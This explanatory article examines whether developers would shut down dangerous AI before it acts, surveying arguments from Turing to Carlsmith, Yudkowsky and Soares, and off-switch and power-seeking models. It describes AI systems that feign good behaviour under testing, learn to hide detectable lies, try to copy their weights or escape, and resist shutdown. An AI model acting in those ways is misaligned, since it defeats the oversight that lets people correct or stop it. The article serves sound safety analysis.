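# Would researchers shut down dangerous autonomous AI before it could act in the world?

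## The claim and the conditions it depends on

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly build systems that act on a computer as well as answer questions. An autonomous system, or agent, is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. Some scientists and philosophers fear that a sufficiently capable agent could pursue a goal its makers never intended and do great harm in the process. Others think this fear is overblown, and one of their most common replies is that a dangerous system would misbehave before release, in front of the people best placed to switch it off. They reason that every released system was first a test system, meaning a model that its developer is still training, evaluating or trying out inside the company.

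The strongest form of the claim is that the first autonomous machines will be prototypes too weak and clumsy for their errors to do much damage. Their makers will care about safety, if only because they would be among the first to suffer from an accident, so they will watch for signs of trouble. When a prototype shows such signs, they will shut it down or destroy it before it can act in the world, and whoever builds the next version will know what went wrong. The claim is appealing mostly because it requires only ordinary prudence, the kind that keeps a faulty aircraft on the ground, rather than a solution to the hard problem of giving a machine good goals.

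### Who has said it

People have discussed switching off thinking machines for almost as long as computers have existed. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, told BBC listeners that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. But even then, he thought, the human species ought to feel greatly humbled.

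In 2014 Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, listed five things that would all have to happen before superintelligent AI became a problem: people build an AI equal to a human, it comes to understand fully how it works, it improves itself to a superhuman level, it starts to consume resources, and "we fail to pull the plug". He calls the risk improbable, though not impossible. The science writer Michael Shermer (2017) quotes this argument with approval and adds that AI has developed more slowly than people predicted, which leaves time to build in checks at each stage. In support, he cites Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who responded to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by asking whether humans wouldn't notice this happening.

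By December 2024, Schmidt had left Google, and his earlier reassurance had become closer to advice. He told a television interviewer that once systems can improve themselves, somebody had better have a hand on the plug. That advice implies some doubt that people would otherwise reach the plug in time.

The psychologist Steven Pinker comes nearer to the full claim in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the online magazine Edge's collection of replies to that question from nearly 200 public intellectuals. He calls it bizarre to suppose that roboticists will not build in safeguards as they go along, using the common sense that went into food processors and table saws. Progress is so slow, he argues, that every partial step will bring feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". This covers the parts of the claim about weak early versions and makers who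 care. Pinker expects makers to repair and redesign their machines, but he does not say that they would destroy a prototype or give up a line of research because of one. In the same collection, the astronomer Dimitar Sasselov makes a similar but conditional argument that people could easily avoid the pitfalls if AI develops gradually, like evolution, and not in a sudden jump.

Some of the other Edge replies make similar but distinct claims. In *When Is A Minion Not A Minion?*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2015) wants people to work out the rights of thinking machines early, and then to test their conclusions on machines that are "only slightly aware of their goals". He expects the test to go badly, in which case "maybe such work will cease". Early tests may therefore end the research in his scenario, but because human ethics fails to cope with such machines, not because a prototype proves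 dangerous. De Grey also holds that any possible technology that somebody finds desirable will eventually arrive, which is in tension with the hope that anyone will stop.

In *Self-Aware AI*, the writer Rolf Dobelli (2015) says that when programmers have patched a piece of software so often that no single person understands it, they can turn it off and start on a more elegant version. He is talking about narrow tools with goals that people set, such as trading programs and systems that balance the electricity grid. He does not expect this to work against a truly alien machine intelligence, since humans "might not even recognize the onslaught". He is calm about that prospect only because he thinks it is more than a thousand years away.

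Thomas Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, comes at the matter as a computer scientist. A runaway growth in machine intelligence would take four steps, he argues, repeated over and over:

- a system runs experiments on the world;
- it discovers simplifying structures that make hard problems tractable;
- it designs new computing devices and algorithms around them;
- it grants those new devices autonomy and resources of their own.

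Dietterich thinks the only danger lies in giving AI autonomy and resources, and that people can control this danger by limiting what a new system may use. Some object that a devious system could talk people into giving it more. He answers that this makes great science fiction, and that engineers limit the resources of new devices every day when they test them. A developer who follows Dietterich restricts the system before it has done anything wrong, and doesn't need to notice any danger first. Effective limits would also give people more time to notice danger and shut the system down, but a person could accept the claim about limits without the claim about shutdown, or the reverse.

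Some contributors expect humans to win a contest with the machines rather than avoid one. The psychologist Robert Provine (2015), in *Irrational Machines and Humans*, trusts in human cunning and suspicion. Alun Anderson (2015), a former editor of New Scientist, thinks in *AI Will Make Us Smart And Robots Afraid* that people will have had long practice with powerful AI tools by the time anyone builds a human-like machine, and that the robots will be the ones with something to fear. One contributor to *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* imagines that the machines have already toppled humanity and has "no doubt that we would somehow manage to pull the plug" even then. If the shutdown claim is right, that situation would not arise, because researchers would have shut down the prototype long before.

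### How developers make a model, and what it can reach

The claim depends on a fairly clear line between the laboratory and the world. In practice, a model goes through training, evaluation, use inside the company and release, and these stages overlap.

A model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. In the early, largest part of training, a program feeds the model vast quantities of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of what comes next. The model has no access to outside systems at this stage; it only outputs predictions, which another program scores. The model then practices tasks. It attempts each problem many times, and the training program adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that scored well, a method called reinforcement learning. Training an agent requires tasks that involve working software, so a computer now carries out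 the model's output as commands. Developers normally run this practice in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the system away from other machines and the internet. Some tasks, such as looking things up on the web, require some outside access.

Evaluation measures what the model can do and how it behaves, and developers often begin it during training. They look for both useful skills and dangerous ones, including the ability to break into computers. To test for this ability, they have to give the system computers to break into, so the sandbox must hold just when the system is working hardest to get past barriers.

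Next, employees start to use the model for their own work, sometimes well before any customer uses it. An agent that writes a company's software needs access to that software and often to the machines that run it, so its makers deliberately connect it to real systems.

A developer can release a model by keeping it on its own servers and letting customers send requests over the internet, or by publishing the weights. After publication, anyone can keep a copy of the weights, and no one can recall them all.

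A system can therefore reach other computers from the later part of training onwards, through any openings in the sandbox, and in 2026 some test systems did act outside the limits their developers had set. This does not refute the claim, but it makes the deadline for a shutdown earlier. An agent may be able to act in the world months before release, in the middle of a training run that nobody outside the company knows about. Dietterich's fences also have to be in place by then.

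### What "shut down" can mean

People who say that a developer would "pull the plug" may mean any of three acts, which differ considerably in cost and effect.

Stopping a run means ending one training or evaluation job. It is easy, and engineers do it for routine reasons such as a bug or a full disk. Stopping the run doesn't delete the weights, so whatever made the system dangerous is still in the file, and a colleague can start the system again the next morning.

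Withdrawing a model means no longer using or releasing it, which costs the company what it spent on training and what it hoped to earn. The company destroys the model only if it also deletes the weights. Even then, it keeps the training data, the code and the staff who know how to make another.

Halting a programme means no longer developing systems of that kind, either temporarily or permanently. A company that does this gives up its plans and perhaps its reason to exist.

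The writers above differ in which of these they mean. Turing's power switch and Winfield's plug stop a running machine, and neither man says what happens to it afterwards. Dobelli's programmers withdraw one version to work on the next. De Grey's "such work will cease" means that a whole programme halts. The distinction also matters for the evidence, because a hundred cases of engineers stopping a run would be very little evidence that a company would delete a model worth billions, and less that it would leave the field. A defender of the claim can point to stopped runs, which are common, but the claim is only reassuring if companies would also take those larger steps.

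### The five conditions

For the claim to hold, five things have to be true of a dangerous test system:

1. The danger shows itself.
2. It does so while the system is still too weak to do serious harm.
3. Someone with authority decides to stop.
4. The stop works.
5. Every other developer stops too.

Shermer objects that doomsday stories depend on a long series of ifs, and that a failure at any point would cancel the apocalypse. The same logic applies to the reassurance that researchers would shut down dangerous AI before it could act, which depends on five conditions. If, purely for illustration, each condition had a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 59% (0.9⁵). The real probabilities could be much higher or lower, and nobody has measured them. A failed condition would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, since a danger that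 everyone overlooks may come to nothing. But finding each condition plausible on its own doesn't justify the same confidence that all five will hold.

**Researchers would have to notice the danger.** Good performance is a poor guide to what is going on inside software that learns from data, just as a gas boiler can heat a house well while filling it with carbon monoxide. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan make this point about software in an essay extracted in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They write that programmers understand each individual step, but that billions of steps together produce behaviour that is not evident from the design. They ask how anyone would then know when the machine has strayed into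 problems it handles badly. People can also overlook a danger in plain view. Beatrice Golomb, a professor of medicine, warns in the same collection that people may take each small advance of the machines for granted and so miss how much the advances add up to.

**The danger shows while the system is still weak.** The claim depends on how much time passes between the first visible sign of danger and the first serious capacity for harm. Pinker and Shermer expect this interval to be long because progress is slow. The roboticist Joshua Bongard, in another of the extracts that MIRI collected, thinks it depends on the instructions machines are given. He thinks machines that people command to "survive, reproduce, and improve" would teach us the most about thinking, but would probably leave "a very short window of time" in which to learn it. In principle, a system could even become able to do serious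 harm before it gave anyone cause to worry.

**Someone with authority decides to stop.** In an AI company, the engineer who reads the logs and the executive who can call off a launch are usually different people. The premise that "the makers care about safety" therefore has to be true of the executive, even when stopping is expensive. One contributor to *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* sees some ground for hope in earlier technologies such as recombinant DNA, where sober analysis usually prevailed and led to treaties and protocols, but finds the idea of AI safety harder to popularise than biological safety. Michael Vassar, an entrepreneur writing in the same collection, argues that the more decisions people leave to machines, the harder it becomes to take back control. He suggests that if self-driving cars had almost ended road deaths, a human who insisted on driving would look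 irresponsible.

The claim depends on the shutdown working. On 1 August 2012, the Wall Street firm Knight Capital switched on a new automated trading program with a hidden bug, as the writer Nicholas Carr recounts on his blog, Rough Type. The program immediately flooded the exchanges with irrational orders. The danger was obvious and the firm had every reason to stop it, but its programmers still needed 45 minutes to diagnose and fix the fault. In that time, the program made more than four million deals and ran up $7 billion in errant trades, which nearly bankrupted the company. Steve Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, argues that most systems capable of pursuing a goal would serve it better by preventing anyone from turning them off, since a machine that is off achieves nothing. If he is right, such systems would be harder to stop than Knight's program, which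 did nothing to resist.

**Every other developer stops too.** A company that withdraws its own dangerous model deals with the danger from that model, but the danger from autonomous systems in general remains for as long as somebody else is building one. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* describes a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI until he is confident it is safe, and a less careful rival, Dr. Amoral. Each extra month of testing gives Dr. Amoral a month's head start. Today a halt would need the agreement of only a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, but that number may grow. The journalist William Poundstone (2015), in *Can Submarines Swim?*, expects the technology to get ever cheaper and to reach hobbyists, hackers and rogue regimes, some of whom will want machines with a will of their own.

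## Arguments that the danger would, or would not, be seen in time

Whether researchers would see the danger in time depends partly on how gradually AI improves. If each system is only slightly more capable than the one before it, a tendency to misbehave should first appear in a system too weak to do much harm. This is the main reason to expect early signs of danger. Most objections accept that progress may be gradual but dispute the conclusion.

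### The case for early warning

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, that each year AI systems, taken together, become able to do some more of the tasks that people can do. If there is a serious problem with the goals of such systems, he expects some sign of it "well before the point where it's catastrophic". He hopes people would then stop building systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways, and thinks they would have plenty of time to work on solutions.

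The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, quotes this passage to dispute it, but he agrees with much of it. He worries about systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them. Such a system might try to get money, computers or copies of itself, because these would help with almost any goal, including one its makers never intended. He agrees that weak systems of this kind are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them, since they are worse at predicting what people will notice. They are also easier to correct. If a system tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, for example, the lab may notice and shut it down. He also expects researchers to deliberately tempt weak systems to misbehave in environments the researchers are confident they can control.

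Developers also lose money by releasing systems they cannot control. Carlsmith points out that a system that ignores instructions or cheats to collect its rewards isn't much use to anyone, so even a reckless company will test a system extensively before selling it. A harmful release could bring lawsuits, new regulation and a ruined reputation. It could also hurt the people who decided to release the system. He contrasts this with climate change, where a carbon emitter suffers little of the damage, and only much later.

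*How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, adds an argument from engineering. Its author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, to come from a large, planned effort like the Manhattan Project. The author also observes that prototypes are "slow, fragile, and poor-quality" compared with what the same technology can later achieve, so the first AGI would resemble the Chicago Pile, the small experimental reactor of 1942, more than the Trinity bomb test of 1945. Researchers could keep it in a sandbox, set traps to catch malicious behaviour, and install a failsafe that freezes the computer if the system's code starts to change too quickly. The author imagines several years of such experiments before any system could improve itself explosively.

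One commenter under the post goes further and predicts that the first attempt to simulate a human brain will produce a simulated epileptic seizure. Engineers would then improve the simulation with immense difficulty, and for a long time it would think more slowly than a person. The machine running it would use many megawatts and cost as much as a hundred qualified engineers.

The engineering argument is weaker than it was in 2014 because AI systems have changed. Once a company has paid to train a language model, it can run many copies at once, and each copy works faster than a person at many tasks. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* also suggested that perhaps no data should enter the sandbox without human approval and that perhaps nothing should come out, but developers now train agents with working software and, for some tasks, access to the internet. These changes don't weaken Garfinkel's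 argument, which doesn't depend on prototypes being slow or expensive. It requires only a series of systems in which faults show up before the ability to do serious harm.

### Fast machines and slow people

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines that learn may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". Even if a machine has no hidden motives, people may be able to correct it only after the damage is done, just as a driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can brake. Wiener also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water for him. The apprentice sees the danger but can't stop the broom, and he is close to drowning when his master comes back.

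Garfinkel's argument is about how fast AI improves from one system to the next, which might take months or years, while Wiener's is about how fast a running machine acts. Even if AI improves slowly, a model only a little better than last year's could act so fast that it finishes a damaging action while an engineer is still reading the alert. Knight Capital's trading program, which did nothing to conceal its activity, nearly bankrupted the firm in 45 minutes.

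A developer can answer Wiener by making the stop automatic, as with the failsafe that freezes the computer, so that it can act as quickly as the system it monitors. But somebody has to specify in advance what counts as danger, and a learning machine may use strategies that nobody foresaw. An automatic stop therefore works best against misbehaviour that developers already understand.

How fast AI will improve is also uncertain. Carlsmith notes that if AI systems take over more of the work of developing AI, capabilities could rise very quickly, leaving little time between the first alarming incident and a system able to do great harm. He considers the likelihood of this a very open question, and his argument doesn't depend on it. He adds, crediting Garfinkel, that people can make some decisions quickly, such as recalling a product.

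Noticing danger earlier can make up for reacting slowly. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts a meteorite with a flash flood. Astronomers might see a meteorite coming years ahead, leaving everyone time to prepare, whereas somebody caught in a flash flood can survive only by being quick or lucky. Developers who cannot react within minutes therefore have to see the danger coming, which would be hardest with a system that gives no sign of it.

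### Systems that behave well while they are weak

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn". An AI system might have a goal that its makers would reject if they knew of it, and might know that they can retrain it or switch it off. While the system is weak, it pursues its goal best by behaving well. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, good behaviour no longer serves the goal, and it pursues the goal openly. The system needs only a goal that extends beyond the test and a fair estimate of what would happen if it misbehaved now; it does not need to hate people.

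Bostrom argues that gradual progress could mislead people. In one of his scenarios, early systems cause accidents, smarter ones cause fewer, and developers conclude that smarter systems are safer. Carlsmith similarly expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect, and so to make fewer of those attempts even if their goals had not improved. Researchers might then believe that they had solved the problem, or that the earlier misbehaviour had come from the systems' stupidity.

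Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that safe tests reveal little about what an AI would do if it could take over. They compare such tests to making your colleague Bob mock dictator of your town to see whether he would abuse power as dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good conduct would tell you little about what he would do with an army. Any AI that people can safely test is in the same position, they argue, because it doesn't have a real opportunity to take over.

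A researcher could try to trick the system into believing it has an opportunity to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on a system weak enough to be fooled, and that being told about a weapon is different from having built one. Their argument proves less than they think, though. If a system falls for the trap and tries to seize power, researchers have learned something important about it and can shut it down, but they remain uncertain about a system that passes the test.

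There are also reasons to doubt that the treacherous turn would be common. Carlsmith calls pretending to be safe a fairly specific behaviour, because the system has to care about what happens after the test, gain enough from release to make the pretence worthwhile, and escape detection by people who are looking for it. He also expects clumsy deception to come before skilled deception, much as small children tell lies that adults easily see through. But catching clumsy deception doesn't prepare researchers to catch deception by a system much cleverer than they are.

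To gain power in secret, an AI system has to understand both that money, access or copies of itself would be useful and that people will stop it if they catch it. Whether developers see the danger in time depends largely on the order in which it learns these things. If it learns the first well before the second, developers will see a long run of clumsy attempts, as Garfinkel expects. Carlsmith suggests that the two may be closely related, in which case the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, or might not happen at all, even if AI in general improved slowly. Researchers can test part of this by measuring whether a model recognises a test and whether it then behaves differently.

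A system can also turn out to be dangerous even though it passed its tests honestly and there was nothing for its developers to find. Carlsmith points out that a released system will face situations that no test covered, and that it may gain new knowledge and abilities after release.

A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not conclusively settled, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The treacherous turn shows that a quiet period before disaster is possible, but not how likely such a period is.

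### What testing leaves behind

Shutting down dangerous systems creates a selection problem. If developers remove only those that visibly misbehave, the systems left are either safe or good at seeming safe.

Suppose that developers build 100 prototypes, 20 of which would do serious harm if they got the chance. In tests, 15 of those 20 misbehave and 5 behave perfectly. The developers delete the 15, which cuts the share of dangerous systems from 20% to about 6% (5 of the remaining 85). Repeating the same tests would not reduce it further, because every remaining dangerous system passes them.

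Suppose the next 100 prototypes include just as many dangerous ones, but these are better at predicting what the testers look for. Only 5 of them misbehave, and the other 15 pass. The developers delete the 5, and about 16% of the remaining 95 are dangerous. The developers have seen a third as many failures as before, which looks like progress, but the share of dangerous systems among those they kept has more than doubled.

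The example assumes that some dangerous systems can hide. If none can, fewer failures would mean safer systems. Developers would see failures fall in both cases, so they need another kind of evidence to tell the two apart. *Can't we just unplug it?* argues more generally that nobody can guarantee what a program will do just by watching its behaviour from outside. Better tools for examining what happens inside a model would help, but the paper describes the tools of its time as inadequate for detecting a goal or an intention.

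Retraining can also hide a danger. Developers seldom delete a valuable model over a fault they think they can train away. Carlsmith gives the example of a system penalised for lying. Its developers want it to learn not to lie, but they can only penalise the lies they catch, so it may learn to avoid only the lies people would detect. The training might even show it which lies those are. A developer who deletes the model and starts again avoids teaching it this, but has to pay for a new model, which may end up with the same fault.

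### What people do with a warning

A warning shot is an alarming but survivable event that shows a larger danger. Carlsmith expects warning shots if the underlying problem is real, and says they should make people very worried, but he doubts they would be enough. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and some developers will press on because they think the risk is lower than others do, or because they are willing to accept more risk for money or power.

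He draws a comparison with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the highest levels of government began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. He acknowledges that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which would make a response more likely.

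Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they recall that around 2010 people said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025, models had done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reaction as "a collective shrug". They write in *Can we just pull the plug?* that companies dismissed each incident in which a model planned to steal its own weights, saying either that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived for the result to mean anything.

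In the supplement "The Lemoine Effect," Yudkowsky and Soares give one reason people might not recognize the danger in time. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, that others rightly dismiss it, and that by the time the technology has improved enough to justify the alarm, people have learned to regard it as silly. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient.

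If each early alarm really was false, a developer who ignored it made no mistake at the time, and one who stopped work at every false alarm would never finish anything. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves acknowledge that a model that tries to escape in a contrived test may only be acting out the kind of story it has read. Their objection is best understood as a claim about habit, that a series of reasonable dismissals can leave people unprepared for a real alarm. Their account also predates the incidents and pauses of 2026, so it isn't evidence that developers always dismiss warnings.

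Even a developer who takes a warning seriously needs to know what went wrong. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers identified damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line as the probable cause, and found that the pure-oxygen atmosphere had made the fire worse. They changed the design, and six of the seven later Moon-landing missions succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot learn from failures in this way, and instead retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. If so, even when researchers shut down a dangerous model, the builders of the next version may not know what was wrong with it.

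A halt across the whole industry would probably require a warning that also moves politicians and the public. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, lists what such an event would need:

- it has to be likely to happen at all, and to happen early enough to leave time for a response;
- it has to be vivid, sudden and unexpected;
- people have to blame AI for it;
- it has to turn them against further AI development, with a workable policy ready for them to adopt.

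The paper considers several possible disasters and finds weaknesses in each as a warning. If somebody used AI to create a pandemic, investigators might never be able to prove it, and governments might want more AI to help with vaccines. A cyberattack on essential services could also lead to more spending on AI for defence. How vivid an event is also has little to do with how serious it is technically. The paper contrasts the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, which cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours, with the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline in the United States. The Colonial attackers never touched the pipeline's control systems, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for fuel, and the White House became involved.

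*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* mentions, but doesn't analyse, the case closest to the shutdown claim, in which a developer catches an AI system copying its own weights to somewhere outside the company's control. By the post's criteria, this would do well on blame, since there would be no doubt that AI was responsible, but badly on vividness, because nobody would have been hurt. The lack of vividness may not matter for a single company, which needs only its own staff and managers to be alarmed, but it matters much more if every other developer has to stop as well.

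### Putting off a costly stop

The person who can order a stop must also be willing to accept a loss now to avoid a harm that may never come. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay from late 2023, describes cases in which people facing that choice did not act in time. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite explicit warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died. As Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in 2005, the mayor resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm arrived. More than 70,000 people could not leave, and hundreds died. In 2022 NASA kept its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad while managers studied the forecasts, and by the time they were sure a hurricane was coming, it was too late to move the rocket indoors.

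These people decided several times to wait a little longer, each time for a reason, and never decided to accept a disaster. The essay adds that a good decision to stop leaves no evidence that it was right. If NASA had postponed the Challenger launch, there would have been no explosion to prove the engineers right, and people could have complained about the delay.

The essay's main example is OpenAI, where the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but backed down within days. Senior employees were about to receive large payouts from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale would have collapsed without him. The author concludes that a board that tried to shut down a valuable AI system would face similar pressure. One reader objects that the board did dismiss Altman, and that people turned against it only when it failed to give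 a convincing reason. On this reading, a shutdown would hold if there were good evidence of danger. Because the case concerns a person rather than a machine, it is consistent with both interpretations and does little to show which is right.

Pressure to keep an AI system running grows as people come to depend on it. *Can't we just unplug it?* describes how a useful system becomes a foundation for other things people value, which gives those people some reason to oppose removing it. The paper predicts that emotional attachment to AI companions will matter perhaps as much as money. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people, which will design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. Even if everyone knew that the chimpanzees might seize power given the chance, it would be hard to leave them in their cages during a pandemic, or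 while a rival was using its own.

A defender of the shutdown claim has a good reply to much of this. A prototype has no customers, no one is emotionally attached to it, and no hospital depends on it, so stopping early, as the claim recommends, is easier than stopping late. The reply is weaker where a company's own staff already use the system for their work, or where investors are waiting for its release. The prototype that most needs deleting may also be the most capable one, on which its makers have spent the most and from which they expect the most.

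### Several conditions and several developers

If 90% is the chance of each condition considered separately, the earlier figure of 59% for all five assumes that the conditions are independent, meaning that learning whether one held would not change the odds for the others. The figure would be 90% if failures always happened together, and 50% if no two ever did.

Some of the five conditions are probably linked. A company careful enough to look for danger is also more likely to stop when it finds some, and a system that can hide its goals may also be able to resist being switched off. These links make it more likely that all five conditions hold, but also that several fail at once, so a developer who missed the danger could not rely on an easy shutdown later.

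The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge a dangerous system. Suppose that ten companies each hold such a system and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to continue. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. With five companies that chance would be 41%, and with twenty it would be 88%. To bring it down to 10% with ten companies, each would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time.

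The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. Even if they all mean well and study the evidence carefully, their estimates of the danger will differ, and the most optimistic person will be the one who acts. The outcome then depends on the most mistaken member of the group rather than on its average judgment. As a remedy, the philosophers suggest that people in this position give weight to what the others have decided, and sometimes hold back even when they themselves conclude that they should proceed.

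Here too, independence is doubtful. AI companies use similar methods and read the same research, so they may well make the same mistakes. If all ten were always right or wrong together, the chance of at least one going ahead would be only 10%, but whenever one went ahead, all ten would. Competition, however, would raise each company's chance of error above the initial 10%. Carlsmith describes a loop in which one company takes a risk to get ahead, its rivals accept more risk to keep up, and the first company then accepts still more.

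He also warns against taking such models too literally. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first with a new medicine, yet they have not generally abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market punish those who do. Whether AI companies behave more like drug companies or carbon emitters depends on real institutions and can't be worked out from the models' arithmetic.

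### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith estimates the probability that by 2070 power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides the path to it into six steps and estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, so the steps don't have to be independent. The table shows his estimates, their running product, and where the shutdown claim would make a difference if it were true.

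| Step, by 2070 | Probability given earlier steps | Running product | Would early shutdown lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build highly capable systems that plan and understand power, and can afford to | 65% | 65% | No |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | No |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% | Partly, since visible misbehaviour makes a system unattractive |
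| 4. Some released systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Yes, more than any other step |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Partly, if people can still shut systems down after release |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | No |

The shutdown claim bears most directly on the fourth step. If developers reliably caught dangerous systems before release, few would get the chance to do a trillion dollars of damage. Lowering that step from 65% to, say, 20% would reduce the total from about 5% to 1.6%. Carlsmith has already counted some of this effect. He leaves a 35% chance that the fourth step does not happen, and one of his main reasons is that he expects a good number of warning shots first, to which people might respond adequately. Someone who accepts his figures and then lowers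 the total further because they expect researchers to shut dangerous systems down is partly counting the same effect twice.

The figures are rough, as Carlsmith acknowledges. His low and high values for each step give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warns that dividing a prediction into many steps can make the total misleadingly low, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Dividing the shutdown claim into five conditions could make it look weaker than it is for the same reason.

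In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen from 5% to more than 10%, without new figures for the individual steps. Both estimates mainly cover systems that somebody chooses to release, so a system that did serious harm while its developer was still training or evaluating it would mostly fall outside his six steps. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two to the original 5% for power-seeking that doesn't strictly fit the steps, and he doesn't count catastrophes that centre on something other than power-seeking.

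## Mathematical models of machines that can be switched off

The claim that researchers would shut down a dangerous AI in time depends on the shutdown working, but a system that pursues a goal may have a reason to prevent it. Computer scientists and philosophers have studied this problem with mathematical models in which an idealised machine chooses whether to let people switch it off. When they write that the machine "prefers" an option, they mean only that it would choose that option.

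### Why a machine might resist

Omohundro had argued by 2008 that staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning something useful for reaching other goals, even for a machine that is indifferent to its own existence. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses this argument to answer people who have argued that a machine would resist shutdown only if somebody programmed it to protect itself.

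But a machine may have several goals. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Thorstad (2026) applies this reasoning to the pursuit of power in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. By the same reasoning, staying on might be useful to a machine, but the machine still might not resist being switched off.

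Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of Omohundro's argument into theorems. Their model world is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that collects the most reward over time. One state can stand for shutdown, and a machine that enters it never leaves.

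Suppose that a machine gives future rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones and can settle permanently in any one of ten states, one of which is shutdown. It will settle in the state with the highest reward. If that state is shutdown, swapping its reward with another state's will make the machine settle in the other state instead. Across all the ways of assigning the same ten rewards to the states, shutdown has the highest reward in only one case out of ten. The general theorem compares the futures open to the machine after each action. If the futures that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. A machine that is off has only one future, so shutting down tends to be optimal for fewer reward functions than staying on.

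The theorem covers most reward functions, but not all, and developers don't pick reward functions at random. It also describes machines that act optimally, and Turner and colleagues left extending it to trained systems for later work. Turner has since urged caution about extending it this way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he argues trained systems do not optimise reward.

Thorstad challenges the theorem's method of counting with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same method, most reward functions would now favour Dreamland, and developers could make machines safe just by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because a clever machine would treat all those states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what a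 machine will do. This is a good objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. Omohundro's simpler point still holds, because a machine whose only goal requires it to be running has a reason to keep running.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the argument to trained machines. They assume that training determines what a machine does only in situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with the training is equally likely. They then put the machine in a new situation from which it cannot return to any familiar one, and swap rewards as before. The more places the machine could go instead of shutting down, the less likely it is to shut down.

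Their assumption of equal likelihood is hard to accept. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares it to supposing that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes has learned nothing about stealing albino ones. Trained models do apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. He accepts the more modest worry that current training may give models little experience of shutdown requests. Finding out how often real models resist shutdown requires experiments, such as the tests that *ShutdownMod* (2026) builds from recorded runs.

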